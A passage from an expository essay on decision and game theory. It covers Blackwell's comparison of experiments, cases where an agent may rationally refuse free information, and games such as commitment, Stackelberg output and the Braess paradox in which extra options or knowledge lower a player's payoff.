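| **State 1** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **State 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Experiment A never errs in state 2, and B never errs in state 1. Both of A's signals can occur in state 1, where B never gives signal 2, so someone trying to imitate B with A could never report signal 2. But B gives that signal 90% of the time in state 2, so the imitation fails. The same reasoning with the states swapped rules out imitating A with B.

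With the usual payoffs of 10, A gives an expected utility of 9.4 and B gives 9.6. If act 2 yielded 20 in state 2, A would give 13.4 and B 13.2, because errors in state 2 would then lose more utility.

Blackwell found a simple test for comparing experiments with two states and two signals. Starting from even odds, each signal leads to a new probability of state 1. One experiment is at least as good as another for everyone if and only if its two probabilities lie at or outside the other's two. The 80% signal leads to 0.2 or 0.8, and the 65% signal to 0.35 or 0.65. Experiment A leads to about 0.09 or 1, and B to 0 or about 0.91, so both beat the 80% signal, but neither beats the other. The test fits Ramsey's convex graph, on which spreading beliefs further around the same average never lowers the average height.

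An agent who sees the decision before choosing between A and B doesn't need them ranked. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, studies such an agent, who has several sources and will consult only one. In Wang's example, three states are equally likely. One source reveals whether the state is the first, and the other whether it is the third. If the agent earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is the first, the sources are worth 1 and 2/3. If the question is about the third state, the values are reversed. If a coin toss picks the source and the agent is told which one, the value is 5/6 for either question. Neither source alone is therefore always as good as the toss, but a free choice between them is. Wang proves that a set of sources is at least as good as another experiment in every decision exactly when that experiment is a garbling of a fixed lottery over the set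 that discloses the chosen source.

### Why a single number cannot replace the order

A numerical score for informativeness would rank every pair of experiments or call them equal. But for any pair that Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked, one agent strictly prefers the first experiment and another strictly prefers the second, so any score must be wrong for at least one of them.

The most familiar such score is mutual information, which measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, so learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, garbling never raises mutual information, but one experiment can have more of it than another without being better for everyone. Blackwell's order requires a greater average reduction on every concave measure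 of uncertainty, and entropy is only one of them.

Part of the trouble is that mutual information also includes information that doesn't matter to the decision. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, three states have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One available act yields a utility of 1 in the second state only, and the other yields 1 in the third state only. One signal is very good at identifying the first state, where the choice of act makes no difference. It carries about 0.66 bits, compared with about 0.31 for a second signal, but its expected utility is 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the second.

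Having more mutual information at every prior is not enough either, which Rauh and colleagues describe as already known. For example, a signal that reveals the state 40% of the time and is otherwise blank carries more mutual information than the 80% signal at every prior. In the two-state example it carries 0.39 bits against 0.27, yet it gives an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, while the 80% signal gives 8. An agent who wins 10 for a correct guess, loses 90 for a wrong one and may decline to guess would instead prefer the signal that is sometimes blank. That signal is worth 4 to this agent, while the 80% signal is worth nothing because it never makes the agent confident enough to guess.

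### What "every decision" covers

The theorem ranks one source above another only if it is at least as good for every agent, whatever their prior and utilities, which is why so few pairs of sources can be ranked. Letting the prior vary adds little to this requirement. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) shows that the result still holds when the prior and the set of acts are fixed and only the utilities change.

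More sources can be ranked against each other if we consider a narrower range of decisions. Wang discusses the statistician Erich Lehmann's order, which applies to decisions in which higher acts become more attractive as the state rises, as when a doctor treats a more severe illness more intensively. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) instead relaxes the conditions on K and so ranks some pairs that Blackwell's order does not. By Blackwell's theorem, for each additional ranking, some expected-utility maximizer prefers the source ranked lower.

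All these agents decide alone, and the assumptions behind Good's theorem still apply. A state can include what other people will do, as long as they would do the same whichever experiment the agent had. Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which replacing one experiment with another has no negative direct effect, V(A′, b) − V(A, b), in any decision. It does not limit the reaction effect. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state the theorem explicitly for one-person decisions and note that players in some games would rather give up relevant information. Extensions to games, such as the one by Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) in *Comparison of Oracles*, therefore have to compare equilibrium outcomes.

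## Counterexamples that involve only one decision-maker

Philosophers and statisticians have described several cases in which an agent acting alone seems better off refusing free information. Each case drops one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem. The cases involve information rather than added acts because an agent given more acts chooses at once, by its present standards, whereas an agent who gets information first leaves the choice to a later self. That later self may use the information in a way the agent now considers a mistake. Getting information can also be unwise if it takes time to think through or changes what the agent wants, but these drawbacks, though easy to overlook, mean the information isn't free in Good's sense.

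### Beliefs without a single probability

Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. A sealed box holds a second coin, lying heads up or tails up, and the agent has no idea which is more likely. A bet on the tossed coin costs 0.4 and pays 1 if it landed heads. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can learn for free whether the two coins match.

On one view, an agent this ignorant about the second coin should not give it any single probability of being heads up. The agent's beliefs are instead a set of probability functions, one for each value x from 0 to 1. All of them give the tossed coin a probability of 0.5. If the agent learns that the coins match, then for each x

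p(heads | match) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

The probability of heads was exactly 0.5. It becomes x if the coins match and 1 − x if they don't, and either value can be anywhere from 0 to 1. This spreading is called dilation, and the agent knows in advance that it will happen whatever the answer.

Suppose the agent follows a worst-case rule, ranking each act by its lowest expected utility across the functions in the set. Before learning, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Afterwards its lowest expected utility is −0.4, so the agent refuses it and gets 0. An agent who foresees this would give up as much as 0.1 in utility to avoid learning.

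Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, analyze an equivalent case with two urns. They picture the agent as a committee in which each member holds one of the probability functions. In the coin example, a member who is certain that the boxed coin shows heads would bet after a match and decline otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Good's theorem applies to every member, so no member would object to learning the answer if they made the later choice alone. But the committee chooses together, and after either answer it refuses the bet because some member is certain that the bet will lose. Every member can foresee this refusal, so they all agree to pay to avoid learning the answer.

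A more permissive rule excludes an act only if some alternative has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. After learning, this rule permits both betting and declining, so the agent can't predict what it will do. On the function that assigns probability 1 to one outcome for the boxed coin, learning could be worth 0.3, 0.1, 0 or −0.2, depending on those later choices. Paying a tiny amount not to learn gives just under 0.1, which is inside that range, so the rule permits both learning and paying not to learn.

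Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits learning. The rule always permits the choices that a given member would make after each signal. So, by Good's theorem, at least one possible value of learning is, for that member, at least as high as the value of not learning. They conclude that a rational agent may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence but should never have to, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

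Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whom Neth cites in *Rational Aversion to Information*, treat aversion to information as an objection to the decision theories that allow it. The coin case is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes a single probability function and holds for each function in the set. The loss under the worst-case rule arises because the agent applies the rule again after learning the answer. An agent who could commit in advance to betting, whatever the answer, would keep the 0.1.

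### Infinitely many signals

A related problem can arise even when the agent has a single probability function. Someone tosses a fair coin in secret. After heads, they pick a positive whole number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. After tails, they pick one "uniformly" from all the positive whole numbers, so each number has probability zero even though one will be picked. Whatever the number is, an agent who learns it becomes certain of heads. Before learning the number, the agent expects to gain 0.1 from a bet on tails that costs 0.4 and pays 1. After learning it, the agent will refuse the bet, so the agent would again pay up to 0.1 to avoid learning the number.

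The proof of Good's theorem fails at the step p(s) = Σₑ p(s, e). Tails has probability 0.5, but its joint probability with each number is zero, so the sum is zero. The usual axioms rule this out by requiring countable additivity, which means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probabilities must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Neth quotes Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who said that expected utility with a single, countably additive prior was the only theory they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data. The problem comes from the agent's probabilities, and it can't arise when the number of signals is finite.

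### Aversion to risk

An agent with ordinary probabilities may also reject expected utility as a way of ranking gambles. The best-known reason is the Allais paradox, which Ahmed and Salow present as a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. One ticket pays $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11, and another pays $1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. Most people prefer the first. If both tickets also pay $1 million on the numbers 12 to 100, most people switch to the second, which then pays $1 million for certain. No expected-utility maximizer would switch, since the addition is the same for both tickets.

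Suppose these people can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two tickets pay the same. If it isn't, the added prize no longer matters, and both decisions become a choice between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a sure $1 million. They can no longer prefer the first ticket in one decision and the second in the other. So in at least one of the decisions, learning this could lead them to choose the ticket they now reject.

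In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives a numerical example using the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. This rule starts from a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ye's agent squares the probability, which gives less weight to unlikely gains.

| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
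|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gamble 2** | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Gamble 1 is worth 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)², or about 0.28. Gamble 2 is worth −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so the agent picks gamble 1. If it first learns that state 3 is false, gamble 1 is worth about 1.11 and gamble 2 about 1.22, so it picks gamble 2. If it learns that state 3 is true, both gambles pay 0. Looking first therefore gives the agent the same payoffs as gamble 2, and it would pay up to about 0.14 to avoid looking. An expected-utility maximizer would take gamble 2 whether or not it looked first.

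In the tax analogy for Good's proof, the government cared only about total income. Ahmed and Salow observe that if it also cares about equality across the country, choosing the best tax system for each state separately may produce a national distribution it dislikes. A risk-averse agent similarly cares how its outcomes vary across signals, but a choice made after one signal ignores what would have happened after the others.

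These agents violate the independence axiom, which says that an outcome two gambles share should not affect which of them an agent prefers. Defenders of the axiom argue that a bookmaker could exploit such agents by charging them to withhold information. One reply is that the agent isn't wasting money, because it knows it would have abandoned its preferred gamble after learning the information. Ahmed and Salow leave the dispute open, but they warn against defending the axiom on the grounds that free evidence is obviously valuable. Partial evidence can move beliefs away from the truth, and a theory that permits risk aversion may also permit aversion to that risk. Good's theorem is valid whether or not rationality requires independence, but if it doesn't, these agents may be rational and the theorem covers only some rational agents.

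### Evidence that the agent cannot identify

In the next case, from Ahmed and Salow, the person still maximizes expected utility with a single probability function. A dial has 60 evenly spaced positions and no markings, and a glance lets her rule out everything except the hand's true position and its two neighbors. When the hand is at 52, her evidence is that it is at 51, 52 or 53. She is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. Before looking, she declines both. After a glance at 52, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so she buys the bet on odd and loses. She likewise buys the losing bet at every other position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

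She can't work out the answer from the fact that only a hand at 52 would give her the evidence "51, 52 or 53", because she would have to know that this is her evidence, and she can't tell it apart from "52, 53 or 54". Evidence externalism is the view that a person can have evidence without being able to know that she has it. Good's proof assumes that exactly one of the possible signals occurs, but here the things she might learn overlap. Uncertain evidence alone isn't enough to cause the failure. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence in the form of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is in different states.

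Ahmed and Salow answer the objection that she could notice which bet tempts her and buy the other. In their variant, she sees the hand slightly longer when it is at an odd position, long enough to identify the position exactly, but she can't tell that she has had extra time. A glance now always tempts her to bet on odd, so she learns nothing from noticing the temptation. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, for an expected loss of 10 cents.

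Another objection is that, after a glance, she should consider the true position more likely than its neighbors. If she gives the true position a probability of 0.8, looking helps. But whenever she gives each neighbor a probability above 0.25, looking is harmful at some price for the two bets.

The description of the case is still in dispute, because nobody could be in this position if people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle whether people can. They claim only that a principle that depends on the answer can't be a platitude.

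### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Good's proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, because how its beliefs will change is an empirical matter. Psychologists have found that people often update badly, and someone who knows this has reason to suspect that she does too.

In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Without more information, she declines. If she sees the first toss, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will land on the other side. She would then make a bet that, by her present beliefs, has an expected value of −$0.50, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars to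 her.

That toss was irrelevant, so Neth adds a case in which the information is useful. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after one head the correct probability of another is 2/3. At that probability, Ann can make an even $1 bet with an expected value of $1/3, or a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10 and has an expected value of −$2. With probability ε, she overreacts to the first toss and makes the reckless bet. Neth sets her confidence after overreacting at 0.9, but the two bets tie at that figure, so her confidence must be slightly higher for the example to work. The expected value of looking is then (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7.

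Neth proves that any positive probability of misupdating makes free information harmful for some menu, provided that the errors are unrelated to which act is best. The harm may be slight for a given menu, and the second example shows that an agent with small doubts should often still look. Neth suggests that some people avoid checking their investments every day because they fear reading too much into small fluctuations.

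Ann's caution is reasonable if her doubts are, even if she never makes the mistake. The theorem holds for agents without such doubts, but that condition is hard to meet. Ann is deciding whether to give information to her later self, much as an employer might decide whether to give it to an unreliable assistant.

### Settling the response in advance

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make what one does depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose heads or tails based on what the coin is made of, and never find out what that is. Some programs make the same bet whatever the answer, so the menu result applies. That result assumes only that the agent ranks acts consistently, not that they maximize expected utility.

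This advice holds for both the dial and the Allais lottery. A device that bets on odd exactly when the hand is at an odd position would serve the person at the dial well, but looking at the dial does not, because it doesn't give her the complete answer to any question fixed in advance. In the Allais lottery, the person does learn the answer to such a question, but she may then choose differently from how she would have programmed a device to choose beforehand.

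Ye defends a principle closer to Good's. It applies to resolute agents, who are certain that they will follow whichever available plan looks best before the evidence arrives. The principle also covers the choice between two free sources. A more informative source allows a larger set of plans, and a resolute agent judges all of them by its present standards, so the menu result also applies. In the risk-weighted example, such an agent would plan to take gamble 1 and would still take it after learning that state 3 is false.

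The agents in Good's theorem can be resolute without effort because, as Ye shows, the plan that looks best beforehand is also the one they will want to follow after any signal. To be resolute, an agent with the worst-case rule has to take a bet that the same rule would reject after learning. Some decision theorists think rational agents keep to their plans in this way. Others, including Bradley and Steele, think an agent should predict its later choices and treat them as fixed, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. If they are right, Ye's principle is true but gives an agent who expects to abandon the plan no reason to look at the signal. It doesn't help Ann either, since she isn't certain that she will follow her plan.

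### When looking changes the state or predicts it

Planning doesn't protect a decision-maker if looking changes the facts that matter. Suppose a cook can serve a soufflé, which gives a utility of 10 if it rises and 0 if it doesn't, or fruit, which gives 5. The soufflé has a 0.8 chance of rising if the oven stays shut, so serving it without looking gives an expected utility of 8. Opening the door to check lowers the chance to 0.4. The cook then serves the soufflé if it has risen and fruit otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

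The information itself is still valuable. If the cook opened the door with her eyes shut, her best option would be to serve fruit, for a payoff of 5, so seeing the soufflé is worth 2. But opening the door lowers her payoff by 3. Ahmed and Salow rightly exclude such observations from the start, because this one is not free.

Looking can also be correlated with a state that it doesn't cause. In a variant of Schwarz's predictor case, a predictor who is never wrong has put 10 in one of two boxes. She chose the left box if she expected the agent not to look out of the window, and the right box if she expected the agent to look. The agent may take one box and is 90% confident that she won't look. If she does look, she will infer that the money is in the right box and take that one. Causal decision theory judges acts by what they cause, and nothing the agent does now can move the money. Given her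 current probabilities, looking and then taking the right box has an expected value of 1, while not looking and taking the left box has an expected value of 9. She therefore refuses to look, even though the view shows her nothing of interest.

Evidential decision theory instead judges each act by the probabilities conditional on doing it, and in this case it gives 10 either way. If there is only one box, and the predictor fills it only when she expects the agent not to look, the theory recommends not looking. Neth assumes that acts and states are independent, and cites earlier work showing that Good's argument can fail under both theories without that assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to these cases because deciding to look changes the probabilities of the states before the agent has seen anything. An oven or a predictor creates the dependence in these examples, but in a game another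 player can create it by reacting to what the agent knows.

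## Games in which a player loses by being seen to have more options or knowledge

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row has only one act, T. Column can play L, which gives 3 to Row and 2 to Column, or R, which gives 0 to Row and 1 to Column. Column plays L, and Row gets 3.

Now Row gains a second act, B, and both players know it.

| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: T** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
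| **Row: B** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets 1 more from B than from T whatever Column does, so she will play B. Column can work this out, and he switches to R because against B he gets 0 from L and 1 from R. Row ends up with 1 instead of 3, and Column with 1 instead of 2. (B, R) is the only Nash equilibrium of the larger game, so these losses don't depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

Row's loss of 2 has two parts. If Column had gone on playing L, B would have raised her payoff from 3 to 4, a direct effect of +1. Column's switch from L to R then lowers it from 4 to 1, a reaction effect of −3. With A as {T} and A′ as {T, B}, the equation for the two effects becomes

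−2 = (4 − 3) + (1 − 4)

The menu result implies that the direct gain (the first bracket) can't be negative, so an added option lowers a player's payoff only when the reaction effect is negative and larger in size than the direct gain.

We could also let Column switch first and add B afterwards. Row's payoff would then fall from 3 to 0 and rise from 0 to 1, so the switch again contributes −3 and the new option +1. In other games the size of each part can depend on the order, but the total is the same, and the part due to the new option is never negative.

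### Why Row cannot ignore B

Row can still play T, but once Column has switched to R, T gives her 0 and B gives her 1. She gets 3 from T only if Column plays L, and he will do that only if he thinks she is more likely to play T than B. L gives him 2 if she plays T and 0 if she plays B, while R gives him 1 either way.

Row could promise to play T. If Column believed her and played L, she would get 3 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it. Column knows this, so the promise doesn't change what he does. Row is free to decline B when the time comes, but she can't make Column expect her to.

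Row could do this by signing a contract that fines her 2 for playing B and showing it to Column. B would then give her 2 against L and −1 against R, so T would be better in both cases. Column would go back to L, and Row would get 3 without ever paying the fine. A lone decision-maker could never gain from a fine on one of her own acts.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an early description of this pattern in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he calls it the paradox of strategic advantage. A player can benefit when some or even all of their possible outcomes are made worse and none are made better. Schelling treats a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs, as in Row's contract. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he applies the principle to a house sale. If the seller can see that the buyer would forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, the buyer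 can hold the seller to $16,000.

The secret ballot is one of Schelling's examples of a useful restriction. Voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes, but they can also be threatened. If they can't prove it, threats are less useful, because any punishment would be unrelated to how they voted. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, someone making threats could demand to see them and treat a refusal as disobedience.

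He also gives a case in which a player ends up worse off because someone offers him money. Row moves first, and Column sees her move before replying. If Row plays cautiously, Column's best reply gives her 1 and him 10. If she plays boldly, he can choose between a reply that gives her 10 and him 1, and another that is slightly better for him and leaves her with nothing. He would choose the second, so she plays cautiously. Now suppose Row can commit to paying Column 2 if he gives the reply that is worth 10 to her. He would then get 3 from that reply and would choose it, so Row plays boldly and keeps 8. The offer improves one of Column's possible outcomes and worsens none, yet he gets 3 instead of 10.

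### The other player's act as the state

In the language of decision theory, Column's act is the state of the world that Row is uncertain about. Let p be the probability that he plays L. Then

V({T}) = 3p

V({T, B}) = 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

For every value of p, having B is worth exactly 1 to Row, which is consistent with the menu result. But that result compares the two menus at the same p, and here p is 1 when Row has only T and 0 when she also has B. The proof is valid, but it assumes that adding an act doesn't change the probabilities of the states, and in this game it does.

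Row's choice between T and B does not affect p, because the players move at the same time, but p does depend on her menu, which Column knows. If Row has B, she should play it. If she can decide beforehand, in Column's sight, whether to have B, she should choose not to have it, because her payoff is 1 with it and 3 without it. Expected utility theory gives the right answer for both decisions, provided that Row accounts for how the earlier one affects Column.

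Causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices in the case of the predictor who fills boxes, but to the same choice here. Column switches because he sees Row acquire B, so it makes no difference whether she asks what her decision would cause or what it would indicate. She is more like the cook who makes the soufflé more likely to fail by opening the oven. Unlike the oven, which loses heat whenever the door opens, Column switches only if he learns about B, so Row would gain from acquiring it in secret.

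The same explanation appears in work on the value of information. Ponssard, who extended the theory to competitive situations in the 1970s, pointed out that competitors are part of a decision-maker's environment and may change their behavior when the decision-maker gathers information. The state of that environment may then depend on the decision-maker's own actions.

### A firm that sees its rival's output

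Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each firm chooses how much to produce. If one firm produces q, the other earns most by producing (120 − q)/2. When they choose at the same time, each must produce its best response to the other's output, so both produce 40. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 1,600.

Now let the second firm see the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm knows that if it produces q, its rival will produce (120 − q)/2. It therefore earns

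q × (120 − q − (120 − q)/2) = q(120 − q)/2

This is highest at q = 60. The second firm responds with 30, and the price falls to 30.

| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second firm can't see** | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| **Second firm can see** | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, shows that for any straight-line demand of this kind and any constant unit cost below the highest price buyers would pay, the second firm's profit falls to 9/16 of what it was.

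The second firm loses because the first firm knows the second will see its output. Moving later does no harm by itself, since a second firm that couldn't see its rival's output would be in the same position as if both had moved at once. The direct effect of seeing the output is zero, because a firm that already expects its rival to produce 40 learns nothing useful by seeing it. The reaction effect is −700.

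The second firm would like to announce that it will produce 40 whatever it sees. If the first firm believed this, its best response would be 40, and both would earn 1,600 again. But if the first firm produced 60 anyway, the second firm would push the price down to 20 and earn 800 by sticking to 40, while it could earn 900 by producing 30. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) put the point similarly in *Information Geometry of noncooperative games*, writing that the second firm "cannot credibly ignore" what it has seen.

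Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out this empty announcement. If the second firm's strategy is to produce 40 regardless, and the first firm also produces 40, neither gains by changing its own strategy, because the second firm never has to respond to an output of 60. Osborne therefore uses a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's strategy to be a best response from each point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. Only outputs of 60 and 30 meet it. The T and B game doesn't need the stricter standard, because B is better for Row than T whatever Column does.

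A player who moves first can also lose this way. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) report the economist Esther Gal-Or's result that the firm that moves first can be worse off for having information that the second firm can infer.

### Knowledge that makes the other player stay out

In the output example, the information has no direct benefit. Wheeler reproduces another game, from Osborne's textbook, in which the information would be valuable if the other player didn't react. Wheeler connects this game with George Akerlof's analysis of the used car market, where buyers may refuse to trade because they know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones.

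The game has two equally likely states. Column can play a general act, which works equally well in both states, or either of two special acts, each suited to one state. Row can deal with Column or stay out. The payoffs below set one of Osborne's parameters to 0.4.

| | Column: general act | Column: special act, right state | Column: special act, wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: deal** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
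| **Row: stay out** | 1, 0.8 | 1, 1.2 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, each special act has an even chance of being the right one. Choosing a special act then gives Column an average of 1.5 if Row deals and 0.6 if she stays out, which is less than the general act gives him in either case. Row expects him to choose the general act, so she deals, and each gets 2.

If Column knows the state, he can always pick the right special act. This gives him 3 instead of 2 if Row deals, and 1.2 instead of 0.8 if she stays out. Row can't see the state, but she knows that he can, so she expects a special act and stays out. Column then gets 1.2, less than he got when he didn't know the state.

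Learning the state has a direct effect of +1, since Column's payoff would have risen from 2 to 3 if Row had kept dealing with him. Row's decision to stay out has a reaction effect of −1.8. As in the T and B game, the losing player has gained a strategy that is better for him whatever the other player does, and he can't convince her that he won't use it. Column's general act had been credible because he didn't know the state. He would turn down the information even if it were free, as long as Row would know that he had it.

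More generally, Schelling argues that ignorance can help a player if it is genuine and the opponent recognizes it. In one of his examples, a driver at an intersection avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman will ticket a driver who has evidently seen his signal and ignored it, but may think a driver who evidently hasn't seen it is merely stupid.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove a much broader claim, that in almost any game some small change gives a player more information and lowers that player's expected utility, unless one restricts which changes are allowed. They measure information by a single number, such as mutual information, and even a lone agent can do worse with a signal that carries more bits. Some of these changes could therefore lower a player's utility even if nobody else reacted.

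### A new market that lowers a firm's profit

A profitable business opportunity can have the same effect as Row's act B. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer explain how in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). What a firm does in one market can change its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) in another. Its competitors there may then change their strategies, which can help or hurt the firm.

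Suppose a firm and its rival share a market in which the price is 200 minus their total output. Making S units costs S²/2, so marginal cost, S, rises with output. In equilibrium each firm makes 50 units, the price is 100, and each earns 50 × 100 − 1,250 = 3,750.

Then a new market opens that only the firm can enter, where it can sell any quantity at 55. The firm now expands until its marginal cost is 55, so it makes 55 units in all. Every unit that it sells in the shared market now costs it a sale at 55, whereas the last unit used to cost only 50 to make. It therefore sells less in the shared market. The rival expects this and expands from 50 units to 51, and the firm ends up selling 47 units there at 102 and 8 units in the new market. Its profit is

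47 × 102 + 8 × 55 − 55²/2 = 3,721.5

The firm's profit is 28.5 lower than before. If the rival had stayed at 50 units, the firm would have sold 47.5 units in the shared market and 7.5 in the new one, for a profit of 3,768.75. The direct effect is therefore a gain of 18.75, and the reaction effect is a loss of 47.25.

The firm can't avoid the loss by resolving to stay out of the new market, because the rival knows that selling there at 55 is in the firm's interest once it has the chance. A legal ban on entering the market would help the firm, provided the rival knew about it. A high enough price in the new market would also remove the loss, since the direct effect grows faster than the reaction effect as the price rises. In this example, the new market lowers the firm's profit if the price there is between 50 and about 61.6, and raises it if the price is higher.

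How the rival reacts depends on whether the firms' choices are what *Multimarket Oligopoly* calls strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Here they are substitutes, because when one firm sells more, selling an extra unit becomes less profitable for the other. So when the firm cuts back, its rival expands. If they were complements, the rival would respond to less aggressive competition by competing less aggressively itself, which would add to the firm's gain. The paper notes that either pattern can arise whether firms set prices or quantities.

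Cabral and Villas-Boas divide changes in profit in much the same way in *Multiproduct Oligopoly and Bertrand Supertraps*, which studies competing firms that each sell several products whose sales affect one another. They separate the direct effect of these links from a strategic effect that comes through competitors' actions. Under the conditions they derive, the strategic effect hurts a firm if the links would lead it to lower its prices while its competitors' prices stayed fixed.

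### Earning less than a rival who knows less

A better-informed player can also earn less than their opponent even when being better informed does not lower their own payoff. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe two investors who each decide whether to put money into a project of quality θ. An investor gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 if only that investor does, and 0 by staying out. Suppose θ is −1, 0.8 or 2, with equal probability. The first investor knows θ. The second sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when θ is 0.8.

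The first investor stays out when θ is −1 and invests when it is 2, whatever the other does. After a bad signal, the second investor expects to lose money by investing even if the first would join in when θ is 0.8, so the second stays out. After a good signal, investing pays on average even if the first investor would stay out at 0.8, so the second invests. The first investor can then work out what to do when θ is 0.8. The second will invest half the time, so investing gives the first an average of

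0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3

The first investor therefore invests. In this state, the second investor gets 0.8 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one, for an average of 0.4. In the other two states the two earn the same amount, so the investor who knows less earns more overall. The first investor knows the project's quality but not whether the second will invest, and sometimes invests alone. The second knows less about the project but, after a good signal, can be sure that the first will also invest.

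Awaya and Krishna prove that this can also happen when quality varies continuously. The result requires a wide enough spread of possible qualities and a signal that switches sharply from bad to good at some quality between 0.5 and 1. If the switch comes below 0.5, the informed investor becomes too cautious for the result to hold, and earns more than the other investor when the signal is sharp enough.

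They stress that this is a comparison between two players in one game, so it doesn't show that information has a negative value. To find its value to the first investor, we have to change what that investor knows and solve the game again. Suppose both know that the first investor has no information at all about θ. The second still follows the signal, since that is best whatever the first does. The first can only invest always or never, and always investing gives

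(−2 + 0.3 + 2) / 3 = 0.1

With full information, the first investor earns (0 + 0.3 + 2) / 3, or about 0.77, slightly less than the second investor's 0.8. Knowing the project's quality is therefore worth about 0.67 to the first investor.

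## Equilibria in which an added option leaves everyone worse off

In the T and B game, Row could have protected herself by giving up B. But when all the players get a new option, they can all end up worse off even though none of them would benefit from giving it up alone. The best-known example is the Braess paradox.

### A shortcut that adds 15 minutes to every trip

Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. If one route had more drivers, it would take longer and some of them would switch, so in equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route. Every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

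Then the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is faster than a wide one, so the new route is the quickest for each driver whatever the others do. They all take it, and every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

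*Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL, a mathematics group at Heidelberg University, shows that no driver gains by leaving the new route. A driver who goes back to an old route spends 40 minutes on a narrow road shared with everyone else and then 45 on a wide road, for a total of 85 minutes.

The direct effect of the shortcut saves each driver 25 minutes, since the trip would have fallen from 65 minutes to 40 if nobody else had changed routes. The reaction effect adds 40 minutes.

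The drivers reach this outcome because each considers only their own travel time. One more car on a narrow road adds 0.01 minutes to the trip of every other driver on it. With 4,000 drivers on the road, the added time totals about 40 minutes, as much as the driver's own time there. Someone who moved from a narrow road to a wide one would lose 5 minutes but save the other drivers a total of about 40.

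The shortcut could have reduced the average travel time slightly. If 500 drivers took it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5. The average would be about 64.7 minutes, the lowest possible. But any of the 3,500 could save 22.5 minutes by switching to the shortcut, so this pattern would not last.

### Braess's example and the amount of traffic

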